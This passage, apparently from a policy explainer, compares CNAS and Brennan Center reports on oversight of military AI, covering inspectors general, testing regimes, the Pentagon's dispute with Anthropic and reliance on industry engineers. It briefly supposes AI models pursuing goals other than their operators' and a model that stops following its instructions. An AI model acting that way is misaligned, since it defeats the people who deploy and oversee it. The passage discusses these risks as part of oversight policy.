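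Inspectors general are the auditors and investigators inside federal agencies, and they can demand documents that a congressional committee might wait months to get. The Pentagon's inspector general could examine whether a contractor tested its own product, or whether officials waived a test they should have required. But the defence secretary can lawfully block an inquiry that needs access to operational plans or certain other secrets if he judges that national security requires it. Congress must then be told, and the secretary must give his reasons. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025, and the next one will presumably know that the same could happen again.

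### Where CNAS and the Brennan Center differ

Both think-tank reports oppose leaving the judgement of military AI to the companies that sell it, but they focus on different failures. CNAS worries about models that pursue goals other than their operators'. It calls the urgency of the Pentagon's AI strategy "appropriate", and wants better testing so that the armed forces can rely on what they deploy. Toh and Ayoub worry at least as much about models that do exactly what their operators want. For example, an AI system that sifts Americans' personal data without a warrant may be perfectly aligned with the official using it. They ask for evidence that a system is effective, safe and lawful before the military adopts it, and are much less persuaded by the argument for speed.

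CNAS therefore attributes the Anthropic dispute partly to differing views on how to handle a model's reliability, which fits Amodei's argument about weapons, while Toh and Ayoub treat it as a question of law and rights, which fits his argument about surveillance. A better testing programme might have resolved the disagreement about reliability if the Pentagon and Anthropic had agreed beforehand on how reliable Claude would have to be, but it could not have resolved the one about law and rights.

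They also differ over how close the companies should be to government. CNAS points out that most of the technical talent is in industry, and suggests that agencies give some experts security clearance in advance and keep them on call through existing contracts with AI developers. Toh and Ayoub warn that industry leaders already have a growing say in the buying, testing and oversight of technology they profit from. In an emergency, an OpenAI engineer may be the best person to explain why an OpenAI model has stopped following its instructions, but should not decide whether the Pentagon keeps using it. To keep those jobs separate, the government needs permanent staff who understand the engineer's explanation well enough to disagree with it.
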